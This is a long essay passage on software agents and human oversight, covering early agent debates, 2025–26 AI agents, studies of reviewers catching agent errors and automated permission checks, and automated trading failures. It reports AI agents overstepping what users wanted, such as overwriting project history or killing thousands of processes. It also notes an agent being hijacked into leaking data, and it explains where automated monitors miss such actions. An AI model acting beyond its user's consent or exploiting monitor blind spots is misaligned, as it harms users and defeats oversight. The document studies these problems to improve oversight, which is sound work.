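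Shneiderman's larger concern was responsibility. He argued that people who understand and control a system will take responsibility for what they do with it, whereas talk of intelligent agents encourages them to blame the computer and lets designers neglect the screen in front of the user. An accident at one of the debates helped his case. Someone borrowed his autofocus camera without knowing that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and took a roll of mostly unusable pictures in which the speakers were blurred and the poster behind them was sharp.

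Maes replied that Shneiderman's examples involved trained users and tidy data, while agents were for untrained people facing a web that nobody could chart. Maes argued that people with too much to do have to delegate, and would not want to repair a car even if its engine had a perfect interface. A driver who uses a mechanic gives up control of the details and probably never learns about engines, but gains time to learn other things.

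The comparison works better for chores than for choices, because drivers and mechanics usually agree on what counts as a working car, but there is no similar standard for an interesting newspaper. Maes recognised this problem in an interview with Edge, an online magazine. An agent that selected someone's news might show them a narrower and narrower range of articles, so her group also built one that left the newspaper whole and highlighted the articles it predicted the reader would like. This keeps the other articles in view, though a busy reader may still look only at the highlights.

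Maes answered the worry about companies exploiting agents by arguing that information about a user should belong to that user. Firefly, which Maes had helped found, was working with Netscape and Microsoft to promote a technical standard that would have required websites to ask for each piece of personal information, but the web did not develop that way.

By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer together. Maes agreed that users must understand their agents and be able to bypass them, and she had deliberately chosen tasks in which a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page. Shneiderman accepted that software could adapt "below the table", as a car engine adjusts itself out of sight, if the controls stayed predictable. But a driver still decides where the car goes, whereas hidden software that ranks films or news influences what people watch and read,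 so Shneiderman conceded more than his comparison suggests.

### Why the products of the 1990s failed

In 1995 Maes expected the email agent to become a product within about two years, according to Elon University. By 1998 there was so much publicity for software agents that the writer Douglas Rushkoff complained in *Will Software Agents Rob Us Of Our Identities* about the press releases filling his inbox, but few of the products lasted.

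Some early agents had personalities but could do little. Microsoft's Bob, which put cartoon helpers in a cartoon house, had already failed by the time of the debate, and Clippy, the paperclip in Microsoft Office, became notorious for offering unwanted help. Telescript needed special software on every computer an agent might visit. AT&T closed the main Telescript network in 1996 as businesses moved to the open web.

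Learning agents had different problems. Maes's method worked only for tasks that people did repeatedly, and it gave no advantage unless different people did them differently. An agent could learn where someone filed their email but could not plan their first trip to Lisbon. Programmers also had to choose which features of a situation the agent would record, and Maes and Kozierok wrote their own email and calendar programs to make the agents easier to connect. A company would have had to repeat much of that work for each new application.

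The most successful technique, collaborative filtering, stopped looking like an agent. Firefly used it to recommend music and films by finding people with similar tastes, and online shops and streaming services later adopted it. Shneiderman had already noticed that Firefly's description of its website did not contain the word "agent".

### What language models changed

In the 1990s Maes doubted that anyone would ever build agents with common sense. Language models have largely overcome that obstacle. They learn from an enormous amount of text, so they can follow an ordinary request without having watched the user for months. They can also attempt tasks the user has never done. According to Boston Global Forum's *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?*, an agent built on such a model can potentially do anything that text can describe, from playing a video game to running a social media account.

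A language model starts out with information about what people generally want, but much less about its particular user. Maes's agents, by contrast, learned only from what their user had done, and they used those examples to calculate a confidence score that the user could compare with a threshold. A language model can also give a confidence figure, but the user has no simple way to tell what it is based on.

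Maes remains optimistic about agents but not about how companies build them. In early 2025 she told Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, that "extremely naive" engineers were neglecting how people and computers interact, and that people trusted agents' answers when they shouldn't. Shah, who also builds agents, warned in *Here come agents* (2025) that developers who ignored users and their circumstances would produce "glorified Clippys".

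### The agents of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, initially to people who paid $200 a month for ChatGPT. Willison (2025) reports in *Introducing Operator* that OpenAI called it the company's first agent, and that chief executive Sam Altman defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently". Operator used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, but it was less independent than Altman's definition suggests. The user had to take over to log in or enter payment details, and Operator asked for approval before important steps, such as placing an order or sending an email. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some tasks, including bank transfers.

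Shopping agents also needed the user's confirmation before buying. In April 2025 Amazon began testing Buy for Me, which bought goods from other companies' websites once the customer had confirmed the order. From September, Americans could buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT after confirming the order and payment. In November Google introduced an agent that would watch a product's price and, when it fell far enough, buy the product after checking with the shopper. Google's browsing agent for Chrome, launched in January 2026, also stopped for confirmation before making a purchase or posting on social media.

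Companies were also preparing for users who would not be there to confirm each action. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, lets a shopper sign instructions in advance, such as what to buy and the maximum price. An agent can then complete the purchase while the shopper is asleep. The signed instructions are similar to Telescript's permit, and they move the shopper from being in the loop to only setting limits.

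### Which predictions held

Negroponte's personal news summary is now an everyday product. Elon University records that he also predicted agents would become the dominant way for people and computers to communicate. That has come only partly true, because people do a great deal by talking to chatbots but still tap and click most of the time. Maes was more accurate in treating agents and ordinary screens as complements. Operator, for example, worked by clicking buttons designed for people.

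Shneiderman was right about the talking products of his time, but he underestimated natural language, which he thought had failed. Notes like OLIVER's on what people read and buy also exist now, but companies keep most of them, and the people they describe have limited power to stop the note-taking. This is very different from what Licklider and Taylor, or Maes, had in mind.

Lanier's prediction that outsiders would target the agent has held up well. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* describes "hijacking", in which a malicious outsider instructs an agent to hand over confidential information. Wired's *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines* renews his warning about advertising. It argues that commercial pressure shapes what agents offer and that their convenience makes people reluctant to question them. It is much harder to establish whether people have simplified themselves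 to suit their agents, and neither Lanier's anecdotes nor the products' success settles the question.

The founders mostly wanted software to take over chores. McCarthy and Selfridge's program would ask for advice, OLIVER would handle minor matters so that its owner could attend to larger ones, and Negroponte's early machines would argue with the architect. Maes went furthest towards handing over choices, saying in the 1997 debate that people sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and wait for an agent to suggest a film. Maes's group also built Kasbah, a marketplace for second-hand books and CDs where sellers decided what their goods were worth and left the haggling to their agents. A seller might tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and hold out for most of two months.

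Today's shopping agents divide the work differently. The user still presses "buy", but the agent can do the searching and choose what to show. A shopper who is shown only three coats can reject them all, but won't see a fourth that they would have liked better.

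## Do human reviewers catch the errors of machines?

A shopper who presses "buy" or a developer who approves a command is the last check on an agent's mistakes. The main positions in this debate differ on how well such checks work. Hill and Gerras expect busy reviewers to approve almost everything. People who want to keep human decisions rely on reviewers to notice what the machine missed, as Petrov did. The middle position depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Researchers have measured that share, or something close to it, in several fields, and the results vary widely.

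### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why supervising a machine is hard decades before anyone had AI agents to supervise. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked mainly at industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators stood by for emergencies. Designers often automated a plant because they thought its operators were unreliable. They then left the operators whatever jobs they couldn't work out how to automate, including rescuing the plant when the automation failed. Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect trouble:

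- Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Emergencies also demand more skill than normal running.
- Operators need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing. Nobody gets that time in an emergency.
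- Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't fix this, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks.

Asking an operator to check a computer's decisions is also illogical if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator can't follow the decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A more reliable machine makes these problems worse, because the operator gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

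### Why people approve what they should refuse

Reviewing an AI agent's actions is easier in one respect than the work of Bainbridge's operators, because the agent pauses for approval. But either automation bias or approval fatigue can make the reviewer's decision worthless.

Automation bias can affect even the first decision. The machine's answer arrives before the person has formed a view, so it becomes the starting point, and disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Mitchell and colleagues add that people take shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer is right.

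Approval fatigue grows with repetition. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each request properly takes 20 seconds. A careful reviewer would spend over five and a half hours reading for every dangerous request they found, and nearly every check would seem wasted. Approving without reading would feel just as safe until it let a dangerous request through.

The requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble between AI agents and their users' files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had standing approval, which some users give to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases (some reports involved both problems) the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it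 approves whatever code the script contains.

### One dangerous command

The 13.6% catch rate in the earlier calculation comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check called auto mode.

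| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports figures for each reviewer and for their disagreements, and the other cells were calculated by subtraction. The automated check blocked 89% of the commands. Its block rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5%.

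The table also shows that the testers did worse on the commands that the software's check missed, stopping 5.2% of them compared with 14.6% of those it caught. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check, but they stopped only six.

There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human attention. Anthropic was testing its own product and sells models that are more useful when they can run for hours without interruption. The testers' own projects weren't at risk, so they probably cared less than a developer would about a command that might delete work. A reviewer could also catch every error by refusing every command, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

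Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less decisively. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, and a model did the grading. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so many users had stopped reviewing altogether and would have had no check at all without an automated one.

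In Yan's simulated day, people who decided on each action separately did much better than 13.6%, blocking about 60% of the assistant's overreach. Seven of the 18 requests went too far, so refusing was a normal part of the job, and each request came with a plain description of its consequences. People refused most often when the consequence was easy to picture. About 79% wouldn't let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% stopped it from calling the airport. Participants felt in control whichever permission system they used, including the one that let the most overreach through, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how well the review works.

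### Plans and commands

Users of Claude Code reject a far larger share of its plans than of its individual permission requests, which suggests that plans are a better place for human review. A rejected plan may not contain an error, because the user may want something else, but the user is the best judge of what they want. For example, a developer knows whether they wanted to replace the old database but may not know what a line of shell script will do to it.

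Software seems to have the opposite strengths. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for instance, has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

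This favours asking people about aims and consequences, and leaving most individual commands to software. But an agent may not do what its plan says, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to the agent's actions. Something still has to check the actions against the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that permission systems keep their limits in place when the agent changes its plan, and treat what the agent may do separately from what the user asked for.

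### What reviewers do with experience

Anthropic's data from February 2026 show that people change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% among people with roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupt the agent more as they gain experience, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to around 9%, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text.

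Anthropic's explanation is that users stop approving each action beforehand and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something looks wrong. This moves them from in the loop to on the loop, and it might be a sensible use of limited attention. But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error, and someone who has approved everything in advance has more actions left to interrupt. The approach also fails for any action that does its damage before the user can react. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* points out that on complex tasks, the agent itself pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

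Records of code review are less encouraging. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Their median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code waited in a queue rather than because anyone studied it for longer.

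If the agents had improved, approving more of their code would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of the code's quality, but they have some evidence that improvement isn't the whole explanation. Approval rose more with each reviewer's own experience than with the date, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. The reviewers who became most lenient also had the largest drop in comments.

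### When a person and a machine do worse than the machine

In many other fields, a person sees a machine's answer and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all of which worked this way. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a common scale for comparing results from different tests) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

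Whether people and AI did better together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one study cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, human review adds least on tasks where the machine is already better, and the number of such tasks grows every year.

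Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) follow up in *AutoAnalysis* by combining 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the pair again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Pairs did better when they divided the work than when both did the same task. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some of the inputs may be wrong.

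These averages leave out much of the purpose of oversight, because most of the experiments measured accuracy, errors or quality on ordinary tasks. A reviewer might be worth having even if they spoil ten good answers for every disaster they prevent.

### Two readings of the same X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's estimate and with or without the patient's clinical history. The benchmark was the pooled opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their average performance. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

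The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's. Its advice helped when it was confident that nothing was wrong, but did harm when it was unsure. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, which is the reverse of automation bias, and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the image, and a faint shadow leads the radiologist to raise the estimate to 60%. The AI also reports 60% because of the same shadow. The radiologist has learned almost nothing from the AI and should stay at 60%. Someone who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence would go up to 69%.

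Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should have either a radiologist or the AI read most cases alone, and should seldom show a radiologist the AI's answer. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, put more of the blame on the tool, which gave a number without reasons, so a doctor who disagreed could only accept or reject it. The AI was an old image classifier, and newer systems can explain their answers, but an explanation would not automatically stop a doctor from counting the same shadow twice.

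### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise machines would get worse at doing the work themselves. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Zhou's review of the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), 19 experienced doctors found adenomas or cancers in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

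Zhou, a gastroenterologist, has several doubts about the study. The patients differed between the two periods, it is unclear whether they were randomly assigned to be examined without AI, and the study doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which affects how much they find. Three months also seems too short for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of looking less widely. Zhou cites another study in which doctors' eyes moved around the picture less when the AI was on.

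The wider evidence is thin and mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better later, but they assessed only six doctors. AI does seem to help while it is on. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when using AI and 36.7% when working without it. A hospital that never switches the AI off might accept some loss of unaided skill, but its doctors still need that skill to find the growths the AI misses.

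Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who approve an agent's work all day lose touch with it, and that a constant stream of requests encourages quick, shallow judgements. The model could then get worse too. If a company trains a model on what users approve, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the model will learn to write more of them, which gives the next reviewer even less to question. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

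One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only have to evaluate a search engine's results, whereas they have to follow and authorise an agent's actions while it works. The existing data support each side a little. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have found a different way to supervise it, but the code reviewers became more lenient and commented less.

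### Which remedies work?

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, many from other fields, and call for studies of how well they work with agents.

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that they can't use its answer as a starting point. In one version of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed cases without the AI before assessing them with it, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses. Judging first may prevent anchoring without teaching reviewers how to combine the machine's judgement with their own. It also requires them to do the whole job, which gives up most of the time the machine saved. That might be acceptable for a few serious decisions each week, but not for hundreds of commands a day.

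Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers but haven't tested this. Their data offer some support for the idea, because approval rose with each person's own experience. But a newcomer knows less about the project, and Bainbridge's operators needed time to understand the situation before they could take over. Breaks would also have a limited effect. If a break fully restored the attention of Anthropic's testers, the share of dangerous commands they catch would rise from 5% back to only 17%.

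Planting errors is more promising, at least for measuring the problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes sending reviewers harmless but wrong proposals and blocking any they approve from taking effect. If the test shows that approval is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the firm's policy specifies. The test needs a fair number of errors, because even with 20, a reviewer who catches half on average could easily catch anywhere from 6 to 14. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart.

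It is less clear whether planting errors makes people more attentive. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Yan's participants refused far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because bad requests were common, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results against them.

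Sending people fewer requests should reduce fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers 500. A reviewer with an hour could give each request 12 minutes in the first case and about 7 seconds in the second. The paper relies on modelling, not experiments with people. In Yan's study, a group whose software handled eight of the 18 requests blocked 54% of the overreach, no better than the people who saw all 18, though 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

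The oldest remedy is practice. Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or to use a simulator if that was impractical. Operators at one plant switched it to manual at night whenever the managers weren't there, apparently for the same reason. Autor and Manyika prefer tools that keep people doing the work, such as head-up displays, which show flight data in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies the aircraft. They report that airlines have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the aircraft lands itself.

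### Can software do the hesitating?

Auto mode can check a risky action without a person before allowing or blocking it. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. In one case at Anthropic, the check stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs.

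The check starts with a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower step then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the slower step cut the share of wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the check missed 17% of the 52 overreaching actions, up from 6.6% with the filter alone. The agent can't persuade the software to allow a bad action, because the software receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which human reviewers often rely on.

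An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. When Anthropic described the system, a Claude model was checking a Claude agent, and two similar models may misread a request in the same way. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 actions. A check that misses 11% of those dangerous actions would let one through about every 9,000 actions. If whatever misled the agent also misled the check half the time, it would let one through every 2,000 actions. Tests that use obviously dangerous commands can't show which rate is closer to the truth. Using a model from another company as the check might help, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families can also make similar errors.

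Petrov could compare the alarm with radar, and the radiologists improved when they saw the patient's history. In both cases the reviewer had information the machine lacked. Similarly, a developer who has just spoken to a client may know that a folder that looks like rubbish contains the client's only copy of a contract. Neither the agent nor its automated reviewer could work that out from the commands.

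Nobody is clearly answerable for what an automated reviewer lets through. A user who approves a command without reading it has little control, but has still made a choice. Many Claude Code users have had auto mode on by default since August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps. If the automated check wrongly allows an agent to delete a customer's records, the user may never have considered the action, and Anthropic can point to its warning that the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account would require someone who understood the system's limits to accept responsibility for using it.

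That person would also need a way to find out when the check had stopped working, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarms. They could audit a sample of the actions the check allowed, but the audit would be useful only if the auditor still knew the work well enough to recognise a mistake.

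## Financial markets and loops faster than people

Programs have traded in financial markets for decades without a person approving each trade, so markets can show what happens when thousands of automated systems react to one another. Studies of one reviewer checking one agent can't show this. A trading firm's staff choose a program, set its limits and watch the results, but the program may trade thousands of times before anyone notices a problem.

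### The Flash Crash, step by step

American share prices plunged and recovered within one afternoon on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% during a 36-minute event, according to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021). Staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September. Much of their account concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

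1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Minis worth $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms try not to hold much for long, so at about 2:41 they began selling too.
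3. Few other buyers were left, and the fast firms traded mainly with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.
4. The seller's program treated the extra volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, so it sold faster.
5. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts that selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover.
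6. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market.

The fourth step is a feedback loop. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells changes hands once, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If fast traders resell the contracts so that each changes hands five times, sales settle at about 1,640 a minute, and at ten times they settle at 9,000. Above about 11 times they never settle, because every 100 sales in one minute lead to more than 100 extra sales in the next. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) presents a similar model, in which growth is explosive even when fast traders pass contracts on at a modest rate. The real program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause.

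Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified every account trading E-Minis. They found that the fast firms did not start the crash and traded much as they had on the preceding days, but made it worse by competing for the few buyers left. The firms may have had good reasons to do this. In the model from *A market impact game under transient price impact* (2013), two traders who both need to sell repeatedly buy and sell to protect themselves from each other, and their costs rise as they trade more often.

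The regulators' account is incomplete. Drum (2010) quotes a newspaper summary saying that market manipulation did not cause the crash. In 2015, however, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but people still dispute how much his orders contributed.

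### What the five-second pause did

During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange did not match any. No trader could have stopped the matching by pausing alone. Most participants had already paused because the sudden fall had tripped their own automatic risk limits. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed the buyers the market needed.

A shared pause works differently because no firm has to be the first to buy. A firm that offers to buy during a plunge may receive a flood of contracts before it knows why others are selling. While the exchange holds all trades, the firm can post an offer, see other offers, and withdraw its own if it has misjudged. Buyers can accumulate until there are enough to match the sellers.

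The five-second pause gave people almost no time to deliberate. Programs could update their prices, and perhaps a few traders decided to let their programs keep running, but the exchange's staff had made the important decision much earlier, when they chose what would trigger a pause and how long it would last. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control.

The pause may not have caused the recovery, since the selling might have been about to run out anyway. The pause also covered only the E-Mini. At about 2:45 buyers began to disappear from the markets for individual shares, where few trading venues had automatic halts. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash.

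A person could also have helped by giving the selling program a minimum price. The same fund had earlier made a sale of similar size, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in that sale, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. It is hard to separate the effect of the people from that of the better instructions, and the market was also calmer on the day of the earlier sale.

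### Knight Capital: looking for the fault while it traded

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

The system split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had once used a feature called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place, then moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the feature. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

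When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and triggered the old code. With no working counter, the code kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. It made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, and left Knight with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It also sold $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning that Knight did not own them.

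People had several chances to step in. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw a large position building as trading began. Their monitoring tool did not display the firm's limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop an order. The system kept trading while they looked for the cause. They then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

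Knight's staff were on the loop, with authority to disconnect the system, but they used the time to diagnose the fault. They had no written procedure for when to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. At the positions' average rate of growth, an automatic stop at that limit would have ended the episode in about one second.

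Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. A careful review before the software went live would therefore have helped far more than faster reactions afterwards.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the figure into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trading software had no fault, and a person had to confirm the order. According to a 2024 notice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader did not notice the mistake and overrode every warning that the software allowed them to override.

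Two of the limits that stopped the basket were "hard blocks", which a trader could not override, and they blocked $248 billion of it. In total, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion, and the other $189 billion went to a program that would sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a further £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024).

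The trader was in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because the sale could not begin without the trader's confirmation, but that confirmation achieved very little. Hard blocks stopped more than half of the order, and the gradual selling gave the trader time to cancel more than 99% of what remained. A hard block on the value of the entire basket would have stopped the whole order. Such a limit would almost never have blocked a legitimate sale, because a legitimate sale of $444 billion is so implausible.

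### Why a microsecond is worth paying for

Traders compete on speed even when nobody makes a mistake. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces this to a rule at most exchanges that orders are processed continuously, one at a time, in order of arrival.

In their model, several equally fast firms watch the same public news. One posts prices at which it will buy and sell a share. When news makes those prices out of date, the others try to trade at them before the first firm can cancel, which is called sniping. With *N* firms, the posting firm wins this race only one time in *N*.

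Suppose each item of news moves the share's value by *J*, and *a* ordinary investors trade between one item and the next. Each investor pays the posting firm *h*, half the gap between its buying and selling prices (the "spread"). For each item of news, the posting firm earns on average

*a* × *h* − (*J* − *h*) × (*N* − 1) / *N*

and each sniper earns

(*J* − *h*) / *N*

Firms will switch roles until both pay equally well, which happens when

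*a* × *h* = *J* − *h*

If news moves the price by 10p and 19 investors trade between items, *h* is 0.5p. Together the investors pay 9.5p, which the firms share. The number of fast firms, *N*, cancels out of the equation, so adding more of them divides the same amount among more firms without lowering the cost to investors.

Each firm then has a reason to buy a faster connection. If one firm gets ahead, it wins every race until the others catch up, and the firms can end up spending the whole 9.5p on equipment. Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish and colleagues studied brief price differences between the E-Mini and a fund that tracks the same index. The typical difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from exploiting one hardly changed.

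Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Ordinary market data record only the winner's trade, so they obtained the London Stock Exchange's records of all messages, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, for about nine weeks in 2015. A FTSE 100 share had roughly one race a minute, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

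The average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimated that similar races across the world's stock markets were worth around $5 billion a year. They extrapolated that figure from one exchange in 2015. The cost to investors was about 0.005 per cent of the value traded, or 50p on a trade of £10,000. Few individuals would notice that, though a large pension fund might.

### Has automation made trading cheaper?

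The best defence of automated trading is that it has cut costs for ordinary investors. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began updating its published prices automatically instead of having clerks do it, starting on different dates for different groups of shares. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) compared shares before and after the change. Automated trading increased, and the spread between buying and selling prices narrowed, especially for large companies. Because the dates were staggered, a general improvement in the market is less likely to explain the result.

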